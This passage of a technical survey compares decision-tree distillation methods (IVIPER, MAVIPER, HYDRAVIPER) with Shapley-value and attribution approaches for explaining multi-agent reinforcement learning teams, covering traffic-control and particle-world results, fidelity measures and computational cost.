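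Covering both targets did less to keep the adversary away. The adversary reached the real target in 71 per cent of episodes against MAVIPER's defenders, and it succeeded least often against the fitted Q-iteration defenders, which never covered both. Perhaps defenders that wander give the adversary fewer clues.

In predator-prey, a pair of MAVIPER predators made contact with the prey about 54 per cent as often as the original pair. MAVIPER's advantage over IVIPER was statistically significant in only two of the six combinations of team and depth. The task was also easier for the trees than the usual version, because most observations gave only directions, such as whether the prey was to the left or right. In cooperative navigation, MAVIPER teams did significantly better than all the other teams at every depth, although single agents did about equally well under MAVIPER, IVIPER and plain imitation.

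The ranking depends on whether the defenders are measured by success rate or by reward. The defenders from MAVIPER, IVIPER and plain imitation earned about the same reward at depth 6. Milani and colleagues call the reward "somewhat deceptive" because it depends partly on how well the adversary plays.

They also tested MAVIPER's two main changes, the prediction of teammates' trees and the new weights, by removing them one at a time in the physical deception environment. Both changes improved the results, especially when the whole team used trees.

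### HYDRAVIPER: one training set for the team

Predicting every teammate's finished tree takes a lot of computation. Chen, Milani and colleagues (2025), in *Making Teams and Influencing Agents*, look for coordination in the training data instead. HYDRAVIPER works as follows:

1. If the team is large, divide it into smaller groups.
2. Run the latest trees, and label the states they visit with the networks' actions.
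3. Weight each state by how much the group's joint action matters there, and draw one training set for the whole group.
4. Fit each agent's tree separately to this set, using only that agent's observations. Return to step 2.
5. After the last round, choose the best set of trees for each group.

The weight in step 3 compares the networks' joint action $a^*$ with the worst joint action the group could take:

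$$\bar{Q}(x, a^*) - \min_{a} \bar{Q}(x, a)$$

$\bar{Q}$ is the average of the group members' Q-functions, and agents outside the group keep their networks' actions.

Sharing a training set can coordinate trees even when each is trained without reference to the others. In the two-doors game, if the shared sample contains slightly more red lamps than blue ones, both agents' trees will test for red. With separate samples, one tree might test for red and the other for blue. Sharing works here because both agents can see the lamp. If they observed different things, the same sample could still lead to uncoordinated trees.

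To compare the three weighting rules, suppose two agents each have a right action and a wrong one, and both networks choose the right one. The team can earn a reward of 1 or 0. For MAVIPER, we assume the teammate's two actions are equally likely.

| When the team earns 1 | IVIPER | MAVIPER | HYDRAVIPER |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least one agent is right | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Both agents are right | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
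| Agent 1 is right, whatever agent 2 does | 1 for agent 1, 0 for agent 2 | 1 for agent 1, 0 for agent 2 | 1 for both |

In the first row, IVIPER gives the state a weight of 0 for both agents, because a mistake by one does no harm while the other is right. Neither tree therefore trains on the state, and both may get it wrong. MAVIPER's weight is 0.5, because agent $i$'s action matters only in the half of cases where its teammate is wrong. HYDRAVIPER's weight is 1, because the team loses everything if both agents are wrong.

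In the last row, agent 2's action has no effect, yet HYDRAVIPER's rule trains agent 2's tree on that state as often as agent 1's. A small tree may then use comparisons to copy choices that don't matter. Another problem is that the worst joint action may be one that no set of trees would ever take, and the critic's estimate for it may be poor because the original team rarely tried it.

### Spending a limited number of episodes

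Running the simulator often takes a lot of computation, so HYDRAVIPER is designed to use fewer episodes. IVIPER and MAVIPER collect the same number in every round, while HYDRAVIPER counts the examples whose weight is below a small threshold and collects about enough new episodes to replace them. Chen and colleagues prove that an example with a weight of zero keeps that weight in later rounds, because the weights depend only on the original networks' Q-functions, which don't change.

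Suppose the first round collects 50 episodes of 25 steps, and 40 per cent of the examples are always unimportant. Of the first 1,250 examples, 500 are unimportant, so the second round collects 20 episodes. The old examples stay in the count, so the next two rounds collect 28 and 40, and later rounds collect the maximum of 50. This delays some of the collection until the trees have improved, which is the purpose of the rule. But with a budget of 500 episodes, collection would stop after round 13 of 100, and the later trees would learn only from new samples of the old data.

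The last step has to find the best of 100 sets of trees from noisy returns. HYDRAVIPER treats this as a multi-armed bandit problem, named after a gambler choosing among slot machines with unknown payouts. It first tests every set a few times, then repeatedly tests the one with the highest value of

$$\hat{\mu}_m + \sqrt{\frac{c \ln B}{n_m}}$$

where $\hat{\mu}_m$ is the average return of set $m$ so far, $n_m$ is the number of times it has been tested, $B$ is the total number of test episodes and $c$ is a constant. The second term favours sets with few tests. With $B = 5{,}000$ and $c = 4$, it adds 1.38 to a set tested 18 times and 0.69 to one tested 72 times. If their averages are equal, the next test goes to the first. Sets that do badly soon stop receiving tests, which leaves more for the promising ones.

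This rule had a smaller role in the experiments than one might expect. The published formula for the initial tests, $2 \ln B$ rounded up, requires 18 episodes per set when $B$ is 5,000, or 1,800 in total. When $B$ is 1,500, it requires 15 per set, which uses the entire budget and leaves the bandit nothing to allocate. The traffic experiments had budgets of 1,000 and 100, but the formula would require 1,400 and 1,000 episodes for the initial tests alone, so those runs must have departed from it.

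The theoretical guarantee doesn't apply in practice either. In cooperative navigation it requires $c$ to be about 220, but Chen and colleagues found that $c = 4$ worked better than 8 or 16. They suggest that the returns of trained agents vary much less than the theoretical range allows.

### The 2025 comparison

Chen and colleagues compared the three algorithms in two particle worlds, cooperative navigation and physical deception, and in two traffic simulations based on real roads. The Cologne corridor has three junctions and 4,494 vehicles in the morning rush hour, and the Ingolstadt corridor has seven junctions and 3,031 vehicles in the afternoon. The teachers were MADDPG networks in the particle worlds and MPLight, a traffic-control algorithm, in the traffic simulations.

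All the trees had a maximum depth of 4, and every method ran for 100 rounds with 10 random seeds. Each method had 5,000 training and 5,000 validation episodes in the particle worlds, and 1,000 of each on the roads. The table gives the mean scores with 95 per cent confidence intervals.

| Team's policies | Cooperative navigation, penalty (lower is better) | Physical deception, defenders' reward (higher is better) | Cologne, queue length (lower is better) | Ingolstadt, queue length (lower is better) |
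|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original networks | 122.67 ± 1.67 | 8.19 ± 0.50 | 18.94 ± 2.49 | 23.01 ± 1.10 |
| IVIPER | 160.87 ± 4.31 | 6.94 ± 0.52 | 22.06 ± 2.91 | 21.51 ± 2.13 |
| MAVIPER | 144.35 ± 2.12 | 7.74 ± 0.82 | 25.85 ± 5.22 | 24.26 ± 2.54 |
| HYDRAVIPER | 144.48 ± 2.67 | 7.72 ± 0.53 | 16.72 ± 1.51 | 19.77 ± 1.51 |

The running times, in seconds, were:

| Environment | IVIPER | MAVIPER | HYDRAVIPER |
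|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperative navigation | 2,445 | 21,189 | 206 |
| Physical deception | 2,017 | 11,782 | 1,174 |
| Cologne | 33,841 | 37,504 | 13,652 |
| Ingolstadt | 75,928 | 58,676 | 11,264 |

The clearest result is from cooperative navigation, where HYDRAVIPER's and MAVIPER's penalties were both about 18 per cent higher than the original networks', and IVIPER's was 31 per cent higher. MAVIPER took nearly six hours, while HYDRAVIPER took less than three and a half minutes. Predicting teammates' finished trees therefore seems unnecessary in this task if the trees share well-chosen training data.

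In physical deception, the confidence intervals of all three methods overlap. The 2025 comparison uses reward, the measure that Milani and colleagues had warned about, and doesn't report how often the defenders covered both targets. The overlap therefore doesn't necessarily contradict the 2022 result, in which MAVIPER's defenders succeeded more than twice as often as IVIPER's. The comparison also can't show whether HYDRAVIPER preserves the division of labour that MAVIPER's trees had.

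The traffic results reverse the earlier ranking of IVIPER and MAVIPER, though their intervals overlap on both roads. HYDRAVIPER had the shortest queues on both. Its interval is entirely below IVIPER's in Cologne but overlaps it in Ingolstadt. In Ingolstadt, its trees also beat the networks they were copying, so they must sometimes have acted differently.

Plain imitation failed badly in the traffic tasks. Chen and colleagues report average queues of 137.67 in Cologne and 169.43 in Ingolstadt, more than seven times those of the original neural networks. Errors probably built up, because a few bad choices create queues that don't appear in the original team's recordings. In cooperative navigation, plain imitation's penalty was 221.19. In 2022 it had done about as well as IVIPER at this depth, but the measure used then counted only distance to the targets, not collisions.

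The differences in running time partly depend on how many processors the computer has. IVIPER trains the agents independently, so seven processors could each handle one junction. If the Ingolstadt timing is for training one agent after another, IVIPER could finish in about 10,850 seconds on seven processors, slightly less than HYDRAVIPER takes. MAVIPER's trees depend on one another, so they are harder to train in parallel.

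Chen and colleagues also reduced the budgets to 500 training and 1,500 validation episodes in the particle worlds, and to 100 of each in the traffic simulations. In cooperative navigation, HYDRAVIPER's penalty stayed at 144.84, while MAVIPER's rose to 153.66 and IVIPER's to 168.31. In Cologne, the smaller budget cut HYDRAVIPER's running time from 13,652 to 1,865 seconds, and the average queue was 18.77. The shorter running time would help an engineer who wants to change something and retrain the trees.

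With a budget of only 100 episodes of each kind, HYDRAVIPER's queue length was 21.87 ± 1.59, which overlaps with the Ingolstadt networks' 23.01 ± 1.10. Chen and colleagues' claim that HYDRAVIPER does substantially better than these networks at every budget is therefore too strong.

Experiments that removed parts of HYDRAVIPER suggest that the shared training set contributes most to coordination. In cooperative navigation and Cologne, replacing it with IVIPER's separate sets made the results worse at both budgets, though the difference was smaller in Cologne. Either of the two rules for allocating episodes was usually enough on its own, except in cooperative navigation at the lower budget, where using only one did worse than using both. Under the published formula, the bandit has no episodes to allocate at that budget, so either this difference is partly due to chance or the program differs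 from the description.

### Reading a tree for a traffic light

Chen and colleagues publish one of the trees that HYDRAVIPER trained with the smaller budget to control a junction in Ingolstadt. It has ten tests and eleven leaves. Each test compares a threshold with the number of vehicles waiting to make a particular movement, such as turning left from the westbound road. Each leaf names one of three signal phases, which are sets of movements that get a green light together.

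The top of the tree checks the queue on the westbound side street. If the queue is short, the tree manages the north–south traffic on the main road. If it is long, the tree manages the vehicles turning out of the side street. The tests further down determine which phase to use. Queues are whole numbers of vehicles, so a threshold of 0.5 tests whether any vehicle is waiting, and a threshold of 1.5 tests whether at least two are.

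An engineer can explain any decision by following at most four tests. If a driver complains about a long red light on the main road, the engineer can look up the queues at that moment and see which test led to the side street's phase. The tree also shows what would have changed the decision. If the deciding threshold was 3.5 and four vehicles were waiting, one fewer would have led to the other branch.

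The tree is less informative about the team. It tests only the queues at its own junction, not what the other six controllers are doing. Any coordination comes from how the seven trees' thresholds interact as traffic moves along the road. HYDRAVIPER makes the trees perform better as a team, but the engineer would still have to run a simulation or study several trees together to find out whether a long green light at this junction causes a queue at the next.

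Chen and colleagues describe the tree as intuitively sensible, but they acknowledge that their experiments don't show whether such trees help people understand the policies. They say user studies would be needed to find out.

### Why deeper trees did slightly worse

In cooperative navigation, trees of depth 4 did better than trees of depth 2 or 3. Chen and colleagues explain that very shallow trees cannot take into account the positions of both the targets and the other agents. But in all four environments, trees of depth 5 did slightly worse than trees of depth 4, even though a deeper tree can represent everything a shallower one can.

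They suggest that the smaller budget used in these tests didn't provide enough data to coordinate the deeper trees. A tree of depth 4 has up to 16 leaves, and one of depth 5 has up to 32. With 500 episodes of 25 steps, that is about 780 examples per leaf at depth 4 and 390 at depth 5. Neighbouring steps of an episode are similar, and the weighting draws some examples repeatedly, so there are even fewer independent examples per leaf. The extra level may therefore fit accidental patterns in the sample. Since each agent has different observations, those patterns can differ between agents and make their actions less coordinated.

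This explanation is plausible but untested. Repeating the experiment at depth 5 with the full budget would show whether more data removes the disadvantage.

Farooq and Iqbal (2026), in *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation*, found that greater depth did help when they measured agreement with the original networks. They trained trees on 100,000 examples to copy a team of five simulated drones. The trees chose the network's action 91.2 per cent of the time at depth 10, 97.9 per cent at depth 15 and 98.3 per cent at depth 20. At depth 15, each tree had about 1,800 tests, too many to read. They suggest that auditors extract the parts of a tree that lead to likely collisions, which have only 8 to 15 nodes.

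### Splitting a large team

To compute its weights, HYDRAVIPER has to find the worst joint action, which means checking every joint action the team could take. The seven Ingolstadt controllers have 1,944 joint actions. Chen and colleagues split the controllers into two groups, one with 72 joint actions and the other with 27, so the algorithm had to check only 99 for each state.

They tried several ways of choosing the groups. One used the road network to keep neighbouring junctions together. Another measured how much each agent's actions could change the other agents' Q-values, and grouped agents with a strong influence on each other. In both cases, a standard graph-partitioning program searched for two groups of similar size with weak links between them.

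Splitting by the road network reduced the running time by 47 per cent, from 11,264 to 6,026 seconds. Splitting by influence took 6,068 seconds and gave the best average queue length, even though it grouped some junctions that weren't neighbours. All these methods did about as well as training the seven controllers as one group. Random groups were almost as fast, but their queue lengths varied widely between runs.

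Splitting the team into groups brings back part of IVIPER's problem. HYDRAVIPER runs all the trees together when it collects training data, but when it selects the final trees for one group, the other group uses its original networks. The two groups' final trees may therefore come from different rounds and never have been tested together. This apparently did little harm in Ingolstadt, but a city divided into many groups would have many more boundaries where it could happen.

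### More agents, messages and images

The largest team in these experiments has seven agents. Chen and colleagues believe no one had applied interpretable multi-agent reinforcement learning to a larger team of coordinated agents. That claim is too broad, since Boggess and colleagues had already summarised the behaviour of a warehouse team with 19 robots, but it could still be right for copying a team into readable policies. Traffic researchers often simulate dozens or hundreds of junctions, and one simulation with MPLight had 2,510.

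Another test, by Farooq and Iqbal, used up to seven drones that move on a grid, send each other short messages and try to capture three targets. Each drone's tree was fitted separately with CART, without the joint training used in MAVIPER and HYDRAVIPER. The trees matched the networks' actions in 98.2 per cent of cases for three drones and 96.8 per cent for seven. If the seven drones' errors are independent, all seven trees match the networks' actions on only about 80 per cent of steps.

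This accuracy depended on features the researchers had designed, such as the distance to the nearest target and the number of drones in range. When the trees used only the 14 numbers that a drone observes directly, they matched the five-drone team in 78.2 per cent of cases. Trees also copied teams that chose from 128 fixed messages more accurately (97.9 per cent) than teams that sent lists of continuous numbers (about 85 to 86 per cent).

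Copying the drones separately seems to have reduced coordination somewhat. A model built from the trees captured all three targets in 43.8 per cent of episodes, compared with 48.2 per cent for the original networks. Collisions were rare in both cases, at 0.3 and 0.2 per cent. The model also simplifies how nearby drones behave, so not all of the difference comes from the trees. But 68 per cent of the disagreements between trees and networks occurred when a drone had at least three others in range, where coordination is hardest. Farooq and Iqbal didn't test whether training the trees together would reduce these disagreements.

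Students can match how often each agent takes each action and still fail to reproduce the team's behavior. *Multi-Agent Coordination via Support-Preserving Distillation* (2026) gives an example with neural students. Suppose a central teacher policy always moves two agents in opposite directions, choosing at random which one goes left. Students that copy each agent separately will each go left half the time, so half the time they will move in the same direction, which never happens under the teacher. The paper's remedy is to give the agents a shared random signal while they act.

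A decision tree always takes the same action for the same observation, so two trees would each learn a single direction. With separate training sets, they might learn the same one. HYDRAVIPER's shared set would naturally lead to opposite directions, because the more common of the two combinations in the sample would determine both trees. The trees would then cooperate, but they would not show that the teacher also used the other combination.

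Decision trees are also hard to use with images. *Principal Prototype Analysis on Manifold for Interpretable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes VIPER as limited to low-dimensional settings, and the team experiments in this section all used short lists of meaningful quantities, such as relative positions and queue lengths. A tree could test the brightness of pixels, but a rule like "if pixel 4,217 is brighter than 0.3, turn left" explains very little. For agents with cameras, another program would first have to turn each image into quantities such as the distance to a teammate. The tree could then show how the agent uses those quantities, but not how the program obtained them or whether they were right.

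## Comparing the methods on fidelity, stability and cost

Researchers have judged explanations of teams by rewards, win rates, matching actions and users' ratings. A method can do well on one measure and badly on another, so a fair comparison has to start with what each one measures.

### Action agreement

The most direct measure of a student's fidelity is action agreement, the share of situations in which it chooses the same action as its teacher. For agent $i$ with teacher $\pi_i$ and student $\hat\pi_i$, it is

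$$\Pr_{o_i \sim d}\left[\hat\pi_i(o_i) = \pi_i(o_i)\right]$$

where $d$ is the distribution of situations in the test. If the situations come from running the teachers, the result shows how well the students describe the team's normal behaviour. If they come from running the students, it shows whether the students still act like the teachers after their own mistakes.

*Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Physics-Aware Policy Distillation* (2026) shows why it is worth testing a copied policy both on recorded states and in control. The paper describes a decision tree trained to copy a network that balances a pole on a moving cart. On recorded states, the tree's forces were close to the network's. When the tree controlled the cart, it kept the pole up for all 1,000 steps in each of 50 episodes, but it switched rapidly between a few levels of force where the network pushed smoothly. This difference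 did not show up in the success rate or in the agreement on recorded states.

Action agreement also needs a baseline. If a robot stands still in 90 per cent of steps, a student that always stands still agrees with it 90 per cent of the time but doesn't explain when the robot moves. *ReShap* (Qian, Guo and Zhao, 2026) reports an extreme case in which an agent trained to play Ms. Pac-Man took the same action throughout the recordings, so a tree with a single leaf would have copied it perfectly.

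When a teacher samples its actions from a probability distribution, the student's fidelity depends on which teacher action it is compared with. *From Black Box to Executable Logic* (2026) uses the teacher's most probable action. If a teacher turns left with probability 0.6 and right with probability 0.4, a student that always turns left agrees perfectly by this measure, but it matches the teacher's sampled action only 60 per cent of the time.

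Attributions don't output actions, so they need other tests, such as hiding the highest-scoring inputs and measuring how much the output changes. *A Scoresheet for Explainable AI* suggests changing the supposed reason for an action and checking whether the real system's behaviour changes, a test that also works for trees. If, according to a tree, a predator turned because a teammate was within 2 metres, the analyst can move the teammate away and rerun the original network.

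### How small disagreements add up

Joint agreement is the share of steps in which every student matches its teacher. If five agents each agree 95 per cent of the time and their errors are independent, joint agreement is $0.95^5$, or about 77 per cent. All five match their teachers throughout in only about 0.2 per cent of 25-step episodes. The table shows how high each agent's agreement must be for most episodes to match throughout.

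| Agreement of each agent | All five agree on one step | All five agree for 25 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 77% | 0.2% |
| 99% | 95% | 28% |
| 99.9% | 99.5% | 88% |

Real errors are rarely independent. If each of five agents has 95 per cent agreement, joint agreement on a single step can be anywhere from 75 per cent, if their errors never coincide, to 95 per cent, if they always do. The share of perfectly matched episodes could be anywhere from 0 to 95 per cent. The analyst has to count joint matches to find either figure, which takes no extra simulation if each agent's matches have already been recorded.

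An exact match is a strict standard, because many disagreements do no harm. But the guarantees that connect agreement to performance are very weak. *From Black Box to Executable Logic* proves that a single student loses at most

$$\frac{2R_{\max}\,\varepsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

in return, where $\varepsilon$ is its rate of disagreement on the teacher's states and $R_{\max}$ is the largest possible size of a reward. With rewards between −1 and 1, a discount factor of 0.99 and only 1 per cent disagreement, the limit is 200. That is the whole range of possible returns, so the guarantee rules out nothing.

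Farooq and Iqbal had the same problem with their drones. They prove that the networks' chance of an accident is at most the trees' chance plus the number of steps times the rate of disagreement. With 200 steps and 2.1 per cent disagreement, the added term is 4.2. A probability cannot exceed 1, so the bound is useless in practice, as they acknowledge. For a team the bound should be even looser, because any of the five trees can disagree at each step.

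The simulations were more informative because they showed that disagreements between the trees and the original networks had little effect on safety but a larger effect on cooperation. The model built from the trees came within 0.6 percentage points of the networks on the safety measures compared, but its rate of coordinated target capture was 3.7 points lower (82.4 per cent, against 86.1 per cent for the networks). Only 7 per cent of the disagreements occurred when another drone was within two cells, which helps to explain why collisions stayed rare.

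The trees also failed a test of whether the drones took on different roles, scoring 68.8 per cent against a target of 75. Farooq and Iqbal suggest that the trees lacked features describing roles. They don't report the networks' score, so the networks may have had the same weakness.

### Which studies report agreement

Most work on imitating teams focuses on performance. Milani and colleagues judge their trees by performance because they plan to deploy them. Chen and colleagues use return and running time to indicate practical usefulness. As a result, the evidence on MAVIPER and HYDRAVIPER, the two algorithms designed to coordinate a team's trees, is much stronger for performance than for fidelity to the original team.

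Farooq and Iqbal report action agreement for each agent, as do Kazhdan and colleagues for their football players, but neither study reports joint agreement. Veronese and colleagues report only their activation rate, which is a looser measure.

### A better policy can be a worse explanation

The return gap is the teacher's return minus the student's. A student can behave differently from the teacher and still have a gap of zero. If the gap is negative, the student earns a higher return than the teacher, so it must behave differently.

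*Interpretable Policy Distillation for Power Grid Topology Control* (2026) gives an example from single-agent learning. Its tree earned an average reward of 5,584, which was 23.3 per cent more than the 4,530 of the network it copied. Nearly all the gain came from keeping the grid running longer, because the tree lasted about 22 per cent more steps and earned almost the same reward per step. In one scenario, the grid failed after roughly 3,700 steps under the network and about 4,800 under the tree.

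The operator of that grid would have good reason to deploy the tree, but the tree can't be relied on to explain why the grid failed at step 3,700 under the network, because the grid didn't fail at that step under the tree. HYDRAVIPER's trees for Ingolstadt raise the same problem, since they produced shorter queues than the networks they copied.

A student that is too simple to copy everything its teacher does can outperform the teacher by leaving out some of its rare mistakes, which raises the student's return but lowers its agreement with the teacher. Selecting students by return can add to this effect. HYDRAVIPER produces 100 sets of trees and keeps the one with the highest return, even if another set follows the networks more closely. Someone who wants an explanation could run the same algorithm but select the set with the highest joint agreement on the states that the trees visit.

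### When a teammate does something new

Students can match their teachers in every state the team visits and still respond differently when a teammate changes its behaviour. Tang, Fang and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-Agent Imitation Learning*, study this problem for a coordinator that recommends actions to several agents, such as an app that routes drivers. The value gap is the most that any agent loses under a copied coordinator when everyone follows the recommendations. A coordinator's regret is the most that any agent could gain by ignoring its recommendations while the others follow them:

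$$\mathcal{R}(\sigma) = \max_i \max_{\phi_i}\left[J_i(\sigma, \phi_i) - J_i(\sigma)\right]$$

Here $\sigma$ is the coordinator, $\phi_i$ is a way for agent $i$ to deviate and $J_i$ is that agent's expected return. The regret gap is the copy's regret minus the original's.

Tang and colleagues prove that the value gap can be zero while the regret gap grows in proportion to episode length. In their example, the copied coordinator matches the original in every state the original visits, but one agent can deviate at the start and take the group to a state that never appears in the recordings. The original coordinator's recommendations for that state leave the agent no reason to deviate. The copy has no examples from there, so its recommendations may let the agent gain at every later step.

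Recording more normal episodes wouldn't help, because they would never include that state. Tang and colleagues offer two remedies. MALICE works if the recordings already cover every state. BLADES queries the original coordinator for its recommendations in the states that deviations lead to. BLADES is usually possible for a team trained in simulation, since the original networks output an action for any observation.

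In a fully cooperative team, the regret gap can be zero even when the original and copied policies respond very differently to a deviation. Suppose two robots earn 1 per step for 25 steps as long as they stay together, and a fault sends robot 1 the wrong way at the first step. The original robot 2 follows it, and the team earns 24. The copied robot 2 continues alone, and the team earns nothing. Robot 1 doesn't gain by deviating in either case, so both regrets are zero and so is the gap between them. The difference of 24 appears only if the analyst compares the two teams' returns after the same deviation. That difference is one of the terms in Tang and colleagues' breakdown of regret.

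The rollouts used to estimate Shapley values could test whether the students still match their teachers when teammates behave in new ways, because these rollouts replace some agents with idle or random substitutes. An analyst could record what the students would have done in the same situations and measure their agreement with the teachers.

### Stability

Researchers usually check stability by rerunning a method with different random seeds. Chen and colleagues ran HYDRAVIPER with ten seeds, and their confidence intervals show how much the return varied. But trees with the same return can contain different tests. Farooq and Iqbal's trees used between 32 and 38 of the 50 available features across five seeds, but these counts don't show whether the trees used the same features each time.

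Students with high fidelity must mostly agree about actions, but they can still choose those actions for different reasons. If two students each match the teacher in 95 per cent of the same set of situations, they must match each other in at least 90 per cent. The robot in the earlier example pushes a box when it sees a teammate, and always receives a "ready" message at the same time. Its tree might test for the teammate with one seed and for the message with another. Both trees would match the network perfectly in normal play, but only one would correctly predict what the network does when the radio fails.

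Running more rollouts reduces the sampling error in a Shapley value, but not the differences caused by the choice of substitute for an absent agent. If the difference in return between the paired rollouts for one Harvest agent has a standard deviation of 50, the typical sampling error in its Shapley value is about 1.6 with $M = 1{,}000$. Changing the substitute moved Heuillet and colleagues' values by far more than that. Reporting the values under two substitutes is therefore more informative than reporting one set very precisely.

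### Predictions by people

A good explanation should help people predict what the agents will do. The natural measure is how often people correctly predict the agents' actions in new situations, compared with people who saw no explanation. Qian and colleagues used a task of this kind, in which participants saw game states and a readable policy and worked out the agent's next action. They also asked participants how much they trusted the original and copied agents, which is different from how well they could predict them.

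When a study tests whether people can use a decision tree to predict an agent's actions, the result depends on whether answers are scored against the tree or the original network. Suppose people read the tree correctly 90 per cent of the time, and the tree matches the network in 80 per cent of situations. If the two kinds of error are independent, people predict the tree's action 90 per cent of the time but the network's only about 72 per cent of the time, plus the few cases where a misreading happens to match the network. Scoring against the tree therefore measures how readable the tree is, not how well people understand the original agent.

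With a team, people also have to predict combinations of actions. The user studies by Boggess and colleagues come closest to measuring this. They tested answers to questions about several robots' tasks, but did not ask participants to predict each joint action.

### What each method costs

Many of these methods run the simulator repeatedly, so we can compare their compute use by counting rollouts. Monte Carlo Shapley values for three agents with $M = 1{,}000$ take 6,000 rollouts. HYDRAVIPER used 10,000 in the particle worlds, or 2,000 at its lower budget. Explaining contributions and imitating the team therefore take roughly the same number of rollouts at this scale.

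Chen and colleagues trained the original particle-world networks for 60,000 episodes, so copying them took 3 to 17 per cent as many episodes. The traffic networks were trained for 500 episodes. HYDRAVIPER's smaller budget there was 200 episodes, 40 per cent of the original training, and its larger budget was 2,000, four times the original.

The time per rollout varies widely. In Cologne, the difference between HYDRAVIPER's running times at its two budgets suggests that each rollout took about 6.5 seconds. At that speed, computing Shapley values for the three junction controllers with $M = 1{,}000$ would take about 11 hours, while copying the controllers took less than four hours.

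The methods' costs also grow with different things:

- The rollouts for Monte Carlo Shapley values grow in proportion to the number of agents and the number of samples. An exact calculation doubles with each extra agent.
- HYDRAVIPER's rollouts are limited by its budget, but the number of joint actions it has to check for each state grows exponentially with the size of the group. In Cologne, using a tenth of the rollouts reduced the running time by 86 per cent. With seven agents in Ingolstadt, the same cut saved only 43 per cent, probably because checking joint actions took up much of the remaining time.
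- The cost of exact feature attribution doubles with each extra feature and also grows with the number of states. Beechey and Şimşek point out that estimates made by sampling apply to one state and have to be recalculated when the policy changes. Training a network to produce the attributions spreads the cost over all states.
- Summaries take little computing time once the recordings exist. Their cost depends mainly on how many recordings and predicates the analyst uses.

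### Does distillation scale?

Poupart and colleagues object that distillation requires a lot of computation and that large models are hard to explain as a whole with methods such as VIPER, but they present no experiments to support these objections. They acknowledge that Shapley values can also require a lot of computation.

Most of the evidence suggests that imitation doesn't take much computing time. HYDRAVIPER trained decision trees to imitate a team of three agents in under four minutes. In the traffic tasks, trees trained on 200 rollouts performed about as well as the original networks, which had needed more than twice as many episodes to train.

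The results for larger teams are less encouraging. As Farooq and Iqbal's team grew from three drones to seven, each tree's agreement fell only slightly, but joint agreement fell from about 95 to 80 per cent if the errors are independent. Verifying the trees took 18 minutes for three drones, 52 for five and 226 for seven. Over this range, the time grew faster than exponentially, since the first two added drones multiplied it by 2.9 and the next two by 4.3, while exponential growth would multiply it by the same amount each time. The paper describes the growth as slower than exponential. Farooq and Iqbal expect that teams of more than seven or eight would have to be split into groups.

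Poupart and colleagues' argument is strongest for complex observations. The drones' trees needed specially designed features and about 1,800 tests each to be accurate. Qian and colleagues copied agents that play from images, and their decision trees generally did better than linear or logistic regression. But a neural network first reduced each stack of four images to 16 numbers, and the trees don't show what those numbers mean.

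Direct methods don't require fitting a student model, but they may not work for large teams. Kailas and colleagues tested attention maps on teams of three to five agents. Explaining each decision directly also produces one set of scores per agent per step, so the analyst still has to do much of the work of understanding the team.

### What attributions leave out

Chen and colleagues make the opposite criticism, that feature importances and saliency maps highlight parts of the state without showing how policies use them.

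Suppose one robot brakes when a teammate is closer than 2 metres, and another brakes when the teammate is closer than 1 metre or farther than 7. Each robot observes only this distance, which is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 8 metres, so each brakes a quarter of the time. At half a metre both brake, and the distance receives a Shapley value of 0.75 in both cases. The two explanations are identical, even though only the second robot brakes at 7.5 metres. A small decision tree would show each robot's thresholds.

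Attributions for many distances would also reveal the difference, so the criticism applies mainly to explanations of a few decisions. It doesn't apply to Heuillet and colleagues' Shapley values, although Chen and colleagues include them in this category. Those values measure agents' contributions to the return instead.

Li, Siddique and Cao (2025), in *From Explainability to Interpretability*, agree that attributions for individual states don't let people reproduce or predict an agent's behaviour, so they build a readable policy from many attributions. They calculate the features' Shapley values in many states, group states with similar values, and fit a formula to the boundary between groups in which the agent takes different actions. They tested the method on two simple single-agent control tasks.

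Qian and colleagues also applied both approaches to the same agents. They calculated SHAP values for the original policy and trained readable student models on its recorded actions, but didn't use the SHAP values to choose the training examples.

No published study appears to have run attribution and distillation on the same trained team. Such a study could compare the agents' estimated Shapley values in the original team with those in the copied team. If the two teams earned the same return but one copied predator had a much higher Shapley value than its teacher, the copies would be dividing the work differently. A large mismatch would show that the trees were a poor guide to how the original team cooperates, though matching values wouldn't prove that the copies were faithful.

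The table compares the main families of methods by the question each one answers.

| Family | Question answered | Access needed | Cost | Main failure | Best evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley values over agents | How much does each agent contribute to the return? | Policies and a simulator | $2Mn$ rollouts | Values depend on what replaces an absent agent | Heuillet and colleagues removed an agent with a value near zero, and the return stayed the same |
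| Replacing one agent or action | What would the team lose without it? | Policies and a simulator, ideally one that can copy its state | From one extra step per agent to $n+1$ sets of rollouts | Counts shared work more than once and can miss duplicated work | Mahjoub and colleagues found correlations of at least 0.96 with Shapley values |
| Feature attribution | Which observations influenced this action? | The policy and the states it visits | Exact cost doubles with each feature | Overlapping features can share or swap credit | Beechey and Şimşek closely matched exact values in a small single-agent game |
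| Probes and patching | What information does the network contain, and does it use it? | The network's activations, and a simulator for patching | One small model per fact, plus rollouts for each change | A probe can find information that the policy ignores | Mon-Williams and colleagues found that an agent's memory came to represent its partner's speed |
| Clusters and summaries | What does the team usually do? | Recordings, and sometimes predicates | Low once recordings exist | No rule for situations outside the recordings | Users answered questions better with Boggess and colleagues' explanations than with the baselines |
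| Distillation | What would each agent do in a new situation? | Policies that can label new states, and a simulator | 2,000 to 10,000 rollouts for HYDRAVIPER in particle worlds | A student can succeed by behaving differently from its teacher | Farooq and Iqbal found 96.8 to 98.2 per cent agreement per agent, with trees too large to read |
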